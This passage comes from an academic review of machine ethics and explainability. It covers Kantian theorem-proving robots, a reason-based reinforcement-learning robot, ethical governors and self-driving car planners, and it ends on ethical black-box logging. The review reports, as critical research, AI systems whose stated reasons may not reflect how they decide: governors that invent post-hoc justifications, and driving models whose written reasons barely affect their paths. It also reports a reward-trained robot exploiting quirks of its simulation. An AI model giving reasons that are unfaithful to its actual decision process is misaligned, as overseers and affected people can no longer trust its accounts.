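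These principles favour notifying the supervisor about the patient who refuses her medicine. Notification brings some benefit and does not stop the patient from doing anything she planned to do. She may prefer that the supervisor not know, but Hooker and Kim say that a preference is not a plan. If she would lose some privileges as a result, the robot would need her informed consent to the policy beforehand.

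This account of autonomy is too narrow. If a nurse tells a patient's neighbours about the patient's diagnosis against her wishes, this may not interfere with any of the patient's plans, but the nurse has still overridden a decision that was the patient's to make. The medication case also shows that an explicit principle settles little by itself, because the Andersons' robot and Hooker and Kim's robot would take opposite actions, each with a clear justification.

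In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) draws a more ambitious conclusion from the same theory. Behaviour counts as action only if people can explain it both by its causes and by coherent reasons that the agent has for it. For example, a housework robot might leave the dishes because its joints are rusting and a mechanic told it to avoid water. If its owner can regularly make sense of its behaviour in this way, the robot is an agent. But Hooker argues that reasons for unethical behaviour contradict themselves, because an agent who accepts them must accept them for everyone. Such reasons therefore cannot explain the behaviour as action. Hooker concludes that all genuine actions are ethical, and so is a machine that always acts on coherent reasons.

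This argument confuses two kinds of coherence. If it were right, a machine with a coherent rationale for everything it did would also be better than people, who often act without one, and demanding justification would be much the same as demanding good behaviour. But reasons can explain an act without being reasons that everyone could act on. "He wanted a watch and saw no guard" explains a theft. The thief's reasons would defeat themselves if everyone acted on them, but since few people do, they made sense as reasons for what he did that day.

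The tests also leave hard cases open. Suppose a carmaker decides that its cars should not slow down beside parked vehicles near schools, because slowing would delay passengers. If every carmaker did this, passengers would still save time, so the plan can be generalised. The maker need not believe that the car will interfere with any child's plans on a single trip. It can be sure that some child will get hurt over millions of trips, but the same is true of driving at any speed. The maker then has to rely on the requirement to do the most good, which means deciding how much a child's injury matters compared with passengers' minutes, and it cannot work that out from consistency.

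### Kant in a theorem prover

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) automates more of the reasoning than Hooker and Kim do. Singh uses Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs, with a logic for statements about what someone ought to do in given circumstances. Singh adds to this logic Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

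The program takes as input a maxim, which consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". It treats a maxim as universal if everyone acts on it whenever the circumstances hold. The act is prohibited if making the maxim universal would stop it from achieving its goal. If everyone short of cash made false promises, lenders would stop believing them, so the borrower would get no money. The program outputs a proof that the act is prohibited, permissible or obligatory, along with the facts that the proof uses.

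Checking whether an act would still achieve its goal lets the program prohibit acts that would remain possible if everyone did them. Suppose a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. If every mother did this, killing would still be possible, but she could not count on being alive to sleep, since her own mother might have killed her.

With suitable definitions, the program proves that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. The proof requires the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone says it falsely. A liar could then no longer achieve their goal, which requires someone to believe the statement, but a joker still could.

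Singh also considers a famous objection to Kant, that he would forbid lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replies that the murderer hides his purpose, so anyone who lies to him is lying to a liar. Singh gives the program assumptions about what the murderer would believe, and it proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, these common-sense assumptions are too weak to yield a prohibition, and the proof does not use them. The program therefore reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without her argument. Readers can discover this because the proof lists its premises, which most written moral arguments don't do.

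Singh wrote eight tests of whether a program reasons as Kantians would expect, such as whether its obligations ever contradict each other. The new version passes all eight, an older formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the logic without Kant's rule passes none. Singh checked the new version against these tests while developing it, so the perfect score is not independent evidence.

The main weakness is the choice of maxim. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" passes Kant's test, because a few liars called John Doe would not destroy trust. Singh would exclude the name as morally irrelevant but has no general rule for deciding what is relevant. Hooker and Kim require the maxim to use the agent's real reasons, which helps with a person who would lie under any name but helps less with a machine whose programmer wrote the name into the rule.

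The program also needs someone to turn a situation into a maxim. A maxim for a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory may or may not mention the hospital next door. Singh says that the system is not ready for deployment and calls this translation an open problem. A language model could now draft the maxim, but if it left out the hospital, Isabelle would produce a valid proof about a different act from the one the drone was considering.

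### Reasons ranked through correction

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tries to avoid choosing a moral theory. People often decide what to do by weighing reasons, without first choosing between theories such as Kant's and utilitarianism. Dargasz's simulated robot does something similar, and learns new reasons when someone corrects it. The robot combines these reasons with reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for good results.

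The robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk across the bridge, and some fall into the river, where they will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push that person into the water. Suppose one person is drowning and another is blocking the way to the rescue:

1. The simulation supplies the morally relevant facts, which are that someone is in the water and someone is on the bridge.
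2. Each fact triggers a default rule, meaning a rule whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. One rule requires the robot to rescue the person in the water, and the other requires it not to push anyone off the bridge.
3. The robot checks whether any move would satisfy both rules. The quickest way to the drowning person leads through the person on the bridge, so no move does.
4. If the robot has not learned which rule ranks higher, it picks one at random. Suppose it picks the rule against pushing and moves aside.
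5. A "moral judge" responds that the robot should have attempted the rescue, because someone was in the water. The robot then ranks the rule about rescue above the rule against pushing.
6. The next time the rules conflict, a neural network trained to perform rescues takes control and heads straight for the drowning person.

When the robot follows the rule against pushing, a filter blocks moves that would probably push someone, and the robot otherwise continues its delivery. A diagram shows which facts hold, which rules they trigger and which rule ranks higher. Dargasz hopes people will eventually act as the judge, but in the experiments the judge was a program with fixed rules.

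Dargasz compared the robot with a rival that learned from rewards for delivering packages and rescuing people, and from penalties for pushing people. The first two rows below come from the same simulation. The last two come from simulations that involve chance and start with the conflict already under way. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

| Test | Robot | Pushes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable world | Reason-based | 44 | 631 of 631 |
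| Predictable world | Reward-trained | 0 | 874 of 874 |
| 10% chance of drowning at each step | Reason-based | 456 | 761 of 1,000 |
| 30% chance of drowning at each step | Reason-based | 450 | 413 of 1,000 |

In the predictable world, the reason-based robot pushed someone in all 44 runs in which it detected a conflict. The reward-trained robot had learned to wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It also went to the place where someone would fall and waited there. Judged by results, it was morally better than the reason-based robot, although it could not give reasons for its actions.

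Dargasz replies that the reward-trained robot was exploiting peculiarities of the simulation, since real people do not always fall into the water at the same place or stay afloat for the same time. This is a fair point about how far the result extends. But Dargasz did not test a reward-trained robot in the simulated worlds that included chance, because that robot's training method requires a predictable world. We therefore do not know which kind of robot would do better there.

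Explicit reasons did have a practical advantage on a larger map with three bridges. The reason-based robot still worked, but the calculation needed to set the rival's rewards exceeded a two-hour limit.

### When reasons are enough to justify an act

Dargasz claims that an act is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. To meet this standard, the robot must have a comprehensive set of reasons in a plausible order, and its behaviour must always follow them.

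Whether the claim is true depends on what "sufficiently" means. If it means that the reasons for an act outweigh all the reasons against it, few people would disagree. But then someone still has to defend the robot's ranking, as with the 10 to 1 ratio in Baum and colleagues' hospital robot. Later in the thesis, Dargasz drops the word and says only that normative reasons must support the act. That version is false, because there is some reason for almost every wrong act. For example, a thief's wish for a watch is a slight reason to take it.

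The robot on the predictable bridge did not have sufficient reasons in the stronger sense. It could have waited one step and then saved the drowning person without pushing anyone. That was a weighty reason to wait, but the robot had no rule for it. Dargasz argues that the ranking was still sound because the judge did not know how long the drowning person would stay afloat. This may excuse the judge at first. But after 1,000 runs, the makers would know that waiting was safe, and the person on the bridge could fairly ask why they had not changed the robot.

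Even a judge who knew nothing about timing might reject the ranking. Many people believe the duty not to endanger someone is stronger than the duty to save someone else, at least when one life is at stake on each side. Dargasz does not claim to have refuted this view and calls the ranking only arguably sound.

The ranking also ignores probability. When the chance of drowning rose from 10% to 30% at each step, the robot kept trying to rescue people, and pushed people more often than it completed a rescue. Dargasz sees some value in this steadiness, since a tiny change in risk should not reverse a robot's moral priorities. But a large change sometimes should, and Dargasz accepts that a robot ought in principle to be able to consider likely consequences, though he leaves this for future work.

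One of the experiments in Dargasz's thesis contradicts its claim that the design guarantees that behaviour follows the reasons. The robot had learned to deliver packages while someone permanently blocked the left bridge. When that person moved to the right bridge, the network that predicts collisions did not recognise the danger, and the robot pushed someone 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. The rule against pushing had stopped controlling what the robot did, so the failure was not a case of following a bad ranking.

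The robot could also apply a duty differently from the judge. The judge took the rule against pushing to mean that the robot should stay off an occupied bridge. The robot's network had learned only to avoid the collision, so the robot followed closely behind people. A diagram containing the rule "do not push" would not show this difference.

### Searching for a justification afterwards

Most advanced machines do not work from written reasons. *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) proposes a separate program, called an ethico-legal governor, to supply them. When an opaque system proposed an action, such as a manoeuvre by a self-driving car, the governor would search a formal set of moral and legal rules for a justification. It could also check whether the action complied with the rules and control whether the system carried it out. The paper outlines a research programme and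 does not report a working system.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld compare the opaque system to human intuition. Psychologists have argued that people often judge by intuition first and think of reasons later. Society can still hold people to moral and legal standards by requiring acceptable reasons. Benzmüller and Lomfeld argue that a machine, likewise, does not need to be transparent as long as it generates reasons afterward that meet the standards. They acknowledge that these reasons may be independent of how the opaque system works.

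Reasons like that do not reflect how the system made its choice. Suppose a network sends a care robot to Mr Hill before Mrs Lee, who called at the same moment and needs the same help. The governor searches for a justification and finds that Mr Hill needs help and that the robot has to start somewhere, both of which are true. But if the network has learned to put men first, the governor will find an equally good justification every time, and none of them will reveal the bias.

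The justification could be partly faithful if the governor vetoed every action it could not justify. Mr Hill's need for help would then be one of the reasons the robot went to him, because without it the robot would have stayed where it was. His need would explain why the governor allowed the visit, but not why the network chose him over Mrs Lee. A governor that only justifies actions after the machine has taken them cannot provide even this partial explanation.

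A veto also works only if the governor searches as carefully for objections as for support. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want the governor to draw on several moral traditions, but with enough principles to choose from, a program could find a justification for almost anything. The governor should therefore have to show that no stronger reason defeats the one it offers, as Dargasz's default rules can.

Another option in the proposal is a second neural network that learns to produce reasons for the first one's decisions. This is even weaker, because the second network's reasoning would also be hidden. Hooker similarly suggests training a network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then testing whether the reasons are ethical. Even excellent tests would examine the invented reasons, not the ones that produced the output. Benzmüller and Lomfeld hope that feeding the reasons back into training would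 gradually make the invented reasons match the real ones, but auditors would have to check whether it had.

In GenEth, by contrast, the principle ranks the actions, so the clause the robot cites did determine its choice. The reasons Dargasz's robot gives accurately explain its choice between rescuing and not pushing. But they don't explain why the rescue network took one path through the grid instead of another, and on a narrow bridge the path may be what matters.

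### Recognising the facts that matter

All the working designs operate in small worlds. GenEth compares two actions at a time, and Dargasz's robot has two moral duties on a small grid. Two duties leave only one ranking to learn, whereas 20 would form 190 pairs that might conflict. If the order is consistent, the robot could infer some of those rankings from others. The right order may also change with the circumstances. Dargasz's robot always puts a moral duty before its delivery, so it takes the shortest route to someone who is stuck in the water but in no danger, even when a short detour would let it drop off the package on the way.

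People also have to agree on the principles, or at least on who decides. The Andersons rely on a consensus of ethicists. Hooker and Kim rely on consistency, but reach a conclusion about the patient's medicine that the Andersons' ethicists reject. Dargasz worries that any group that judges would impose its own convictions on everyone else, and suggests involving ethicists or using voting and public debate. None of these methods makes the resulting principle correct. But a public body could examine a short list of ranked rules and ask people with different moral views whether they accept it, which it could not do with the weights of a neural network.

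The hardest problem is identifying the morally relevant facts, which has to happen before any principle can apply. In each design, the machine receives these facts from outside. An ethicist enters them into GenEth, programmers choose the maxims and action plans, and the simulation labels the people in the river for Dargasz's robot. A real care robot would have to judge for itself whether a patient who refuses her medicine has made up her mind or is confused. Under the Andersons' medical principle, the answer determines whether anyone may challenge her refusal.

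A robot at a real river might mistake a swimmer for a drowning man and push a woman off the bridge to rescue him. Its rules and their ranking could still be exactly as the judge had taught them, and its account of why it acted would be faithful. An investigator could at least see from that account that the robot had recorded a man drowning, and would know to check its cameras first.

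## How a self-driving car can choose a manoeuvre and account for it

After a self-driving car recognises a cyclist, a solid line and an empty lane, it still has to choose a path and a speed. Its makers have to decide what counts for and against each option and how the car will compare the options. Those decisions limit how they can honestly explain the car's choice to the cyclist afterwards.

### What experts want the car to consider

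Suryana and colleagues asked their 18 experts what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, obeying the rules, fairness, efficiency, comfort, emissions, local custom, and whether other people can tell what the car is about to do. On local custom, one expert observed that Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, a habit that people in California might consider wrong.

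The experts then watched a video of the car behind the cyclist. Some predicted that it would stay behind the cyclist because its makers had programmed it to obey the law, and several expected the person inside to take over and pass. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, thought the car should stay behind. Several others thought it should pass, because cyclists dislike being followed closely and a slow car frustrates the drivers behind it. Experts cited safety as a reason both for waiting and for passing.

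When the researchers asked for a ranking, 12 of the 17 experts who gave one put the cyclist's wish for a safe distance first, and nobody put it last. Nobody put the passenger's wish to be on time first, and ten put it last. Opinion was divided on the policymakers who had the solid line painted for public safety. From all this, Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines:

- The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes before the interests of better-protected people, such as passengers.
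- The car should normally obey the law. It may depart from it if obeying would endanger vulnerable people or cause wider problems such as confusion and discomfort, but only if it can keep everyone safe.
- Any departure must serve the public, and not just the people in the car.

Under these guidelines, the manufacturer may justify a pass by citing the cyclist's discomfort or the growing queue, but the passenger's meeting is not enough. However, nearly every pass shortens a queue, so a manufacturer could cite the public interest even when its real aim was to please the passenger. The ranking was also easy, since it set one person's safety against another's punctuality, and it leaves open how much extra risk to the cyclist is acceptable. Suryana and colleagues cite Milford and colleagues' expert interviews about trolley problems as further evidence of a consensus that cars should minimise risk.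 But a car can reduce one person's risk by increasing another's, so its makers still have to decide how much weight to give each person's risk.

### Scoring each person's reasons

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turned the cyclist scene into a calculation that compared staying behind with passing at a small, medium or large distance. Each option got three scores from 0 to 1, for how well it satisfied a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a driver who dislikes delay, and a cyclist who wants space and does not want to be followed for long. The program multiplied each person's score by a weight and added the results.

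With equal weights, the closest pass ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the widest pass, while giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice.

Most of the interviewed experts would presumably reject a close pass. That option may have won because the program averages the cyclist's score over the whole manoeuvre, so a second or two of dangerous closeness hardly lowers the average. To prevent anyone's reasons from being ignored, the program also multiplies the total by a factor that penalises unequal weights. But under any one set of weights, this factor is the same for all four options, so it cannot change which one wins.

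The earlier simulation in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* has a different problem, because a faithful account of why the car passed the cyclist would begin with the driver's impatience, which is not a sufficient reason under the experts' guidelines. The car followed the cyclist until the driver's score fell below 0.7, and then looked for another path. With the published settings, the score falls that low about 1.8 seconds after the delay exceeds what the driver will tolerate.

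### Planning by risk

Engineers can instead estimate how likely each option is to hurt someone, and how badly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. They score harm from 0 to 1 using American crash data on serious injuries. The score depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and place of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. Mass matters a great deal. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 19 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h.

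The planner works in four steps and repeats them continually as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user. For each person, it uses the moment of greatest risk and not the average.
2. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, lost time and discomfort. If every path is too dangerous, it considers only risk.
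4. It follows the path with the lowest cost.

The risk cost combines four principles:

risk cost = a × average risk + b × inequality + c × worst harm − a × responsibility

The average is everyone's total risk divided by the number of people. Inequality is the average difference in risk across all pairs of people. The worst harm is the highest harm score anyone faces, however unlikely that harm is, raised to a power that makers can choose. The responsibility term subtracts part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. The letters a, b and c are weights.

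Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, while the risk to the car's occupants stayed about the same. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants.

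This suggests that protecting people outside a car may add little risk for its passengers. But the risks in this comparison are the planner's own estimates. When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from simulated accidents, the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for people outside the car. They attribute the difference between estimated risk and simulated harm to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the estimates. So the planner distributes risk as its designers intended, but the simulation does not show that fewer people would be hurt.

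### The cyclist scene in numbers

Suppose the car can see far enough ahead to pass, and another driver is close behind it. The planner has detected three people: its passenger, the cyclist and the driver behind. If the car waits, the driver behind may run into it. If it passes, it may hit the cyclist. In this invented example, chances and risks are per million manoeuvres:

| Person | Waiting: chance × harm | Passing: chance × harm |
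|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 20 × 0.05 = 1 |
| Driver behind | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 20 × 0.05 = 1 |
| Cyclist | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 25 × 0.28 = 7 |

Passing lowers the total risk from 12 to 9 but puts most of it on the cyclist. The average risk is 4 for waiting and 3 for passing, while inequality is 2 and 4 respectively. If the makers raise the worst harm to the tenth power, which brings it down to the scale of the other terms, it is 0.1 for waiting and 3 for passing.

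Waiting also costs the passenger time. In the simulation of the cyclist scene, the car that stayed behind took 17 seconds longer. The next table compares three ways of setting the weights and the price of a second's delay:

| Setting | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing | Choice | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1, delay 0.1 per second | 7.8 | 10 | Wait | Passing would shift too much danger onto the cyclist |
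| Only average risk counts, delay 0.1 per second | 5.7 | 3 | Pass | Passing lowers the total risk |
| All weights 1, delay 0.3 per second | 11.2 | 10 | Pass | The time saved outweighs the unfair division of risk |

The car passes under the second and third settings. Under the second it would pass even if nobody were in a hurry, while under the third it passes only because of the delay. The cyclist might accept one of these reasons and reject the other, so judging the manoeuvre would require a record of the weights as well as of what the car did.

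Critics can also use the stated weights to work out how a design trades delay against injury. In the third setting, a second of delay counts as much as an extra average risk of 0.3 per million for each of three people, or 0.9 per million in total. On the average-risk term alone, the makers are therefore treating about 13 days of passengers' time as equal to one serious injury. A regulator can ask them to defend that figure.

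The driver behind would normally be to blame for a rear-end crash, so the planner might count only half of that driver's risk. The total would then be 9.5 for waiting and 8.5 for passing. If the planner counted only a tenth, waiting would have the lower total. The case for passing depends partly on how much the safety of a driver who follows too closely should matter.

A maximum acceptable risk could rule out a manoeuvre before the planner applies any weights. If the limit were 6 per million for any one person, the car could not pass under any of the three settings, because the cyclist's risk would be 7 per million. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their limit with a similar case, in which the car stays behind cyclists because overtaking is too risky.

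They do not propose values for the weights or the limit. They want a social consensus to set these, but with some choice for users. Letting passengers choose would be a mistake, because passengers save time while cyclists bear the risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that motion planners usually define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. In the example, passing cuts the passenger's risk from 5 to 1 and raises the cyclist's from 2 to 7, so the choice of perspective determines the manoeuvre.

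Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo have criticised such planners for leaving unclear how their designers select ethical principles and resolve conflicts between them. The formula partly addresses this criticism by showing that the weights resolve the conflicts, but an argument for any particular weights is still missing. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) lists value-laden terms that people still have to define before engineers can program them.

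The formula also includes only road users the car has detected. A driver hidden by a bend adds nothing to the average, however badly a head-on crash would hurt them. Before relying on the formula for overtaking, the makers would have to include the risk to people the car cannot see.

### Rulebooks

Weights allow a large enough gain in one respect to make up for a loss in any other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an approach used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook instead puts rules in order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a path would violate it, for example by how long the car would exceed the speed limit. When the rules are fully ranked, the car compares paths by the highest rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

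A higher-ranked rule in a rulebook can justify breaking a lower one. In one example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses.

The cyclist scene is harder because nobody has to crash. Suppose the car can wait, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line and leave a wide gap. Waiting breaks a rule against holding up traffic, squeezing past breaks a rule about clearance, and crossing breaks the rule about keeping to the lane. Each option breaks one rule, so the car breaks whichever rule ranks lowest:

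| Lowest rule | What the car does | How its makers can defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't hold up traffic | Waits | Passing would have endangered the cyclist or broken the law |
| Keep clear of others | Squeezes past | It obeyed the law and kept traffic moving |
| Keep to the lane | Crosses the line | It gave the cyclist space and kept traffic moving |

Censi and colleagues showed a similar effect with a car passing a parked vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when the ranking was reversed.

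These defences are easy to understand, and each one is faithful if the ranking controls the car. But under a strict ranking, even a small breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If lane keeping ranks above traffic flow, the car will follow a cyclist for an hour rather than put one wheel over the line. Designers can write a rule against delaying traffic for more than, say, 30 seconds and rank it above lane keeping, but they then have to justify choosing 30 seconds. They can also give two rules equal rank and combine them with weights, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

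A car's decision can be explained accurately and still follow from a bad rule. In another test, a car travelling at 34 km/h finds two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake and it hits the other vehicle more slowly. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. Its makers can truthfully explain that the other vehicle was on the wrong side of the road. That explanation may help them in court, but it does not justify the harder crash to the people hurt in it.

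Censi and colleagues reported using about 15 rules, and estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They think human safety should always come first, but that the order of the other groups is open to discussion. They also think the important priorities about safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers. This fits Brändle and Schmidt's demand that rules for cars rest on shared commitments, and a ranking of about a dozen groups is short enough for people to debate.

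A public rulebook may leave some priorities open. If it does not rank clearance against lane keeping, manufacturers may put either first, but they have to defend that choice themselves because they cannot cite the rulebook to justify it.

### Features that no planner may weigh

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. In unavoidable accidents, the rules strictly prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although they accept that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who are not involved. The authorities may license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

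The commission thus demands superior results but restricts how a car may achieve them. A manufacturer could not, for instance, program in the Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing the young.

Geisslinger and colleagues follow the ban by leaving age, gender and quality of life out of their harm score. This makes the score less accurate, because the same impact is more likely to seriously injure an 80-year-old than a 20-year-old. A planner that knew people's ages could give older cyclists more room, but it could also give them less protection in a crash because they have fewer years to live. The ban prevents that. It need not stop a car from slowing down near children, who may run into the road, because the car would be using age to estimate the chance of a collision, not the worth of anyone's life.

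The commission's rule on sacrificing people is a reason not to rely on total risk alone. In the numerical example, passing lowers the total by moving danger from two people in cars to a cyclist. The rule is about unavoidable accidents, so it does not directly forbid passing, but the same concern supports a separate limit on the risk to each person.

Engineers can leave age out of a rulebook or a harm score. It is harder to exclude from a network that learns to drive from camera images, because a person's approximate age is visible in the picture. To find out whether such a network treats people differently by age, engineers would have to vary the person's age in otherwise identical test scenes.

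### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some networks trained to drive also produce a written reason for each manoeuvre. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in images and produce both text and a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, describes one that takes in images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The model produces a short text linking a decision to its cause, for example "nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side". Another part of the model then plans the car's path for about the next six seconds.

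Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model that produced only a path. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Nvidia also rewarded Alpamayo-R1 during training when its path matched its text, and reports that this stage made the two 37% more consistent.

These results suggest that learning to write reasons can improve driving, but they do not show that the written reason determines what the car does in a particular case. The part of Alpamayo that plans the path could ignore the text because, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it also draws on the camera images and the car's past motion.

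Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the path changes too. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (*VLADriveBench*, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, this way on an empty street in a simulator. When they replaced its text with one about a pedestrian or a stopped car ahead, its planned path for the next two seconds became 35 to 39 centimetres shorter. After about six seconds of driving, the car was 15 to 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On another route, the model reported obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals, and got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers told it to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

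The same study found that a model's text and actions can agree even when the meaning of the text doesn't influence the actions. They agreed more often in a model called ORION than in Alpamayo. But when the researchers took a text that made ORION plan a shorter path and shuffled its words into nonsense, it had almost the same effect. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect.

Two later studies reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), the model produced nearly the same path in a given scene whether the text called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including ORION and both versions of Alpamayo. The researchers reversed the decision in a model's text, for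 example from nudging left to nudging right. After allowing for the effect of rewording alone, they found that this changed the path much less than blanking out the cameras did. They conclude that the models' reasons are only weakly tied to their driving, although losing all the cameras is such a drastic change that a smaller effect could still matter on the road.

The difference may be partly due to the images. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the unfamiliar simulator probably weakened its vision, giving the text more influence than usual. Manalu and colleagues used real driving footage for some of their tests. But the images cannot be the whole explanation, because *CausalDriveBench* found that the text had no measurable effect on Alpamayo 1.5 even without images or a record of past motion. Differences in how the researchers inserted the text may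 also have mattered. Until someone runs both procedures on the same scenes, a manufacturer has no good basis for telling a cyclist that the model's text explains why the car pulled out.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies whether software can check during a drive that the text and the path agree. This is difficult because the text may refer to things in the scene, such as a cyclist, whereas the path is a list of coordinates. Such a check could catch a car that says it will wait and then pulls out, but it would miss the problem in a model like ORION, whose text and driving usually agree even though the meaning of the text has little effect on the driving.

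### What each account rests on

If the cyclist asks why the car passed, the maker's answer will depend on the design:

| Design | What the maker can cite | What may be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk planner | Estimated risks, weights and limits | The estimates may be poor or the weights indefensible |
| Rulebook | The higher rule that the breach served | The ranking may be bad, or a rule may measure the wrong thing |
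| Driving model with written reasons | A text that the model produced | The reason may be bad, and may not have affected the path |

A risk planner's account accurately describes how the car compared its options, but gives less information about where the numbers came from. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network to predict where other people will go, so the makers may be unable to explain why the chance of hitting the cyclist was 25 in a million rather than 50. Records of many manoeuvres can be used to test such estimates, but not the weights.

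Rulebooks are easier for the public to supervise than risk planners. If a company wants its rulebook-driven cars to pass more often, it has to change a rule's rank or threshold, and people can see what it has given up. A company with a risk planner could get the same result by giving delay slightly more weight, which fewer people would notice. But a risk planner can respond to how dangerous a particular pass is, while a simple rulebook treats a slight breach of a higher-ranked rule as worse than any breach of a lower one.

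None of these papers compares the three designs on the same roads, so they do not show which would injure the fewest cyclists. A learned model might drive best even if its written reasons were worthless.

Engineers can also combine the designs. Suryana and colleagues intend their scoring method as a separate layer that evaluates paths from other planners, including learned ones, and a rulebook could do the same. The account would be only partly faithful, as with a governor that vetoes a network's actions. If the learned model proposed only a close pass and a slow crawl, the maker could explain why the car rejected the close pass, but not why the model never proposed a wide one.

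## Checking a machine's reasons

Suppose a carmaker tells a cyclist that its car waited for 11 seconds and then passed because the opposite lane was empty. The cyclist could challenge this explanation in three ways. Perhaps the car failed to detect an oncoming van. Perhaps the lane was empty, but the car would have pulled out anyway because its passenger was late. Or perhaps the car passed because the lane was empty, but that was not a good enough reason to cross a solid line.

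Each doubt needs different evidence. A recording from the drive can show whether a van was coming. To find out whether the decision depended on the lane being empty, engineers can rerun the car's software on the same scene with a van added and see whether the car still pulls out. Neither method can show that an empty lane justifies crossing the line, so the maker has to argue for that in a form that lets critics find the weak points.

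### What a log has to contain

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed equipping robots with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant facts about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators need the recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it.

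To reconstruct the pass, an investigator would need a log with at least these contents:

- the camera images and other sensor readings, with the time of each
- what the software took them to show, such as "no oncoming vehicle"
- the manoeuvres it considered, including those it rejected, and how it scored or ranked them
- the manoeuvre it chose and its reason for choosing it
- the commands it sent to the steering and brakes, and how the car actually moved
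- any instructions from the passenger or remote staff
- the version of the software and its settings at the time

The log has to keep the images separate from what the software concluded from them. Otherwise the entry "no oncoming vehicle" could mean either that the lane was empty or that the car had missed a van. The log also has to record commands separately from movements, because a brake may not respond as the software intended. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends recording both the movements that a robot's control system commands and the sampled positions of its joints. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) also calls for a record of the successive internal states of any ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident.

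In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Each entry ends with a checksum, a number computed from the entry's contents. If the entry changes, the checksum will normally no longer match it.

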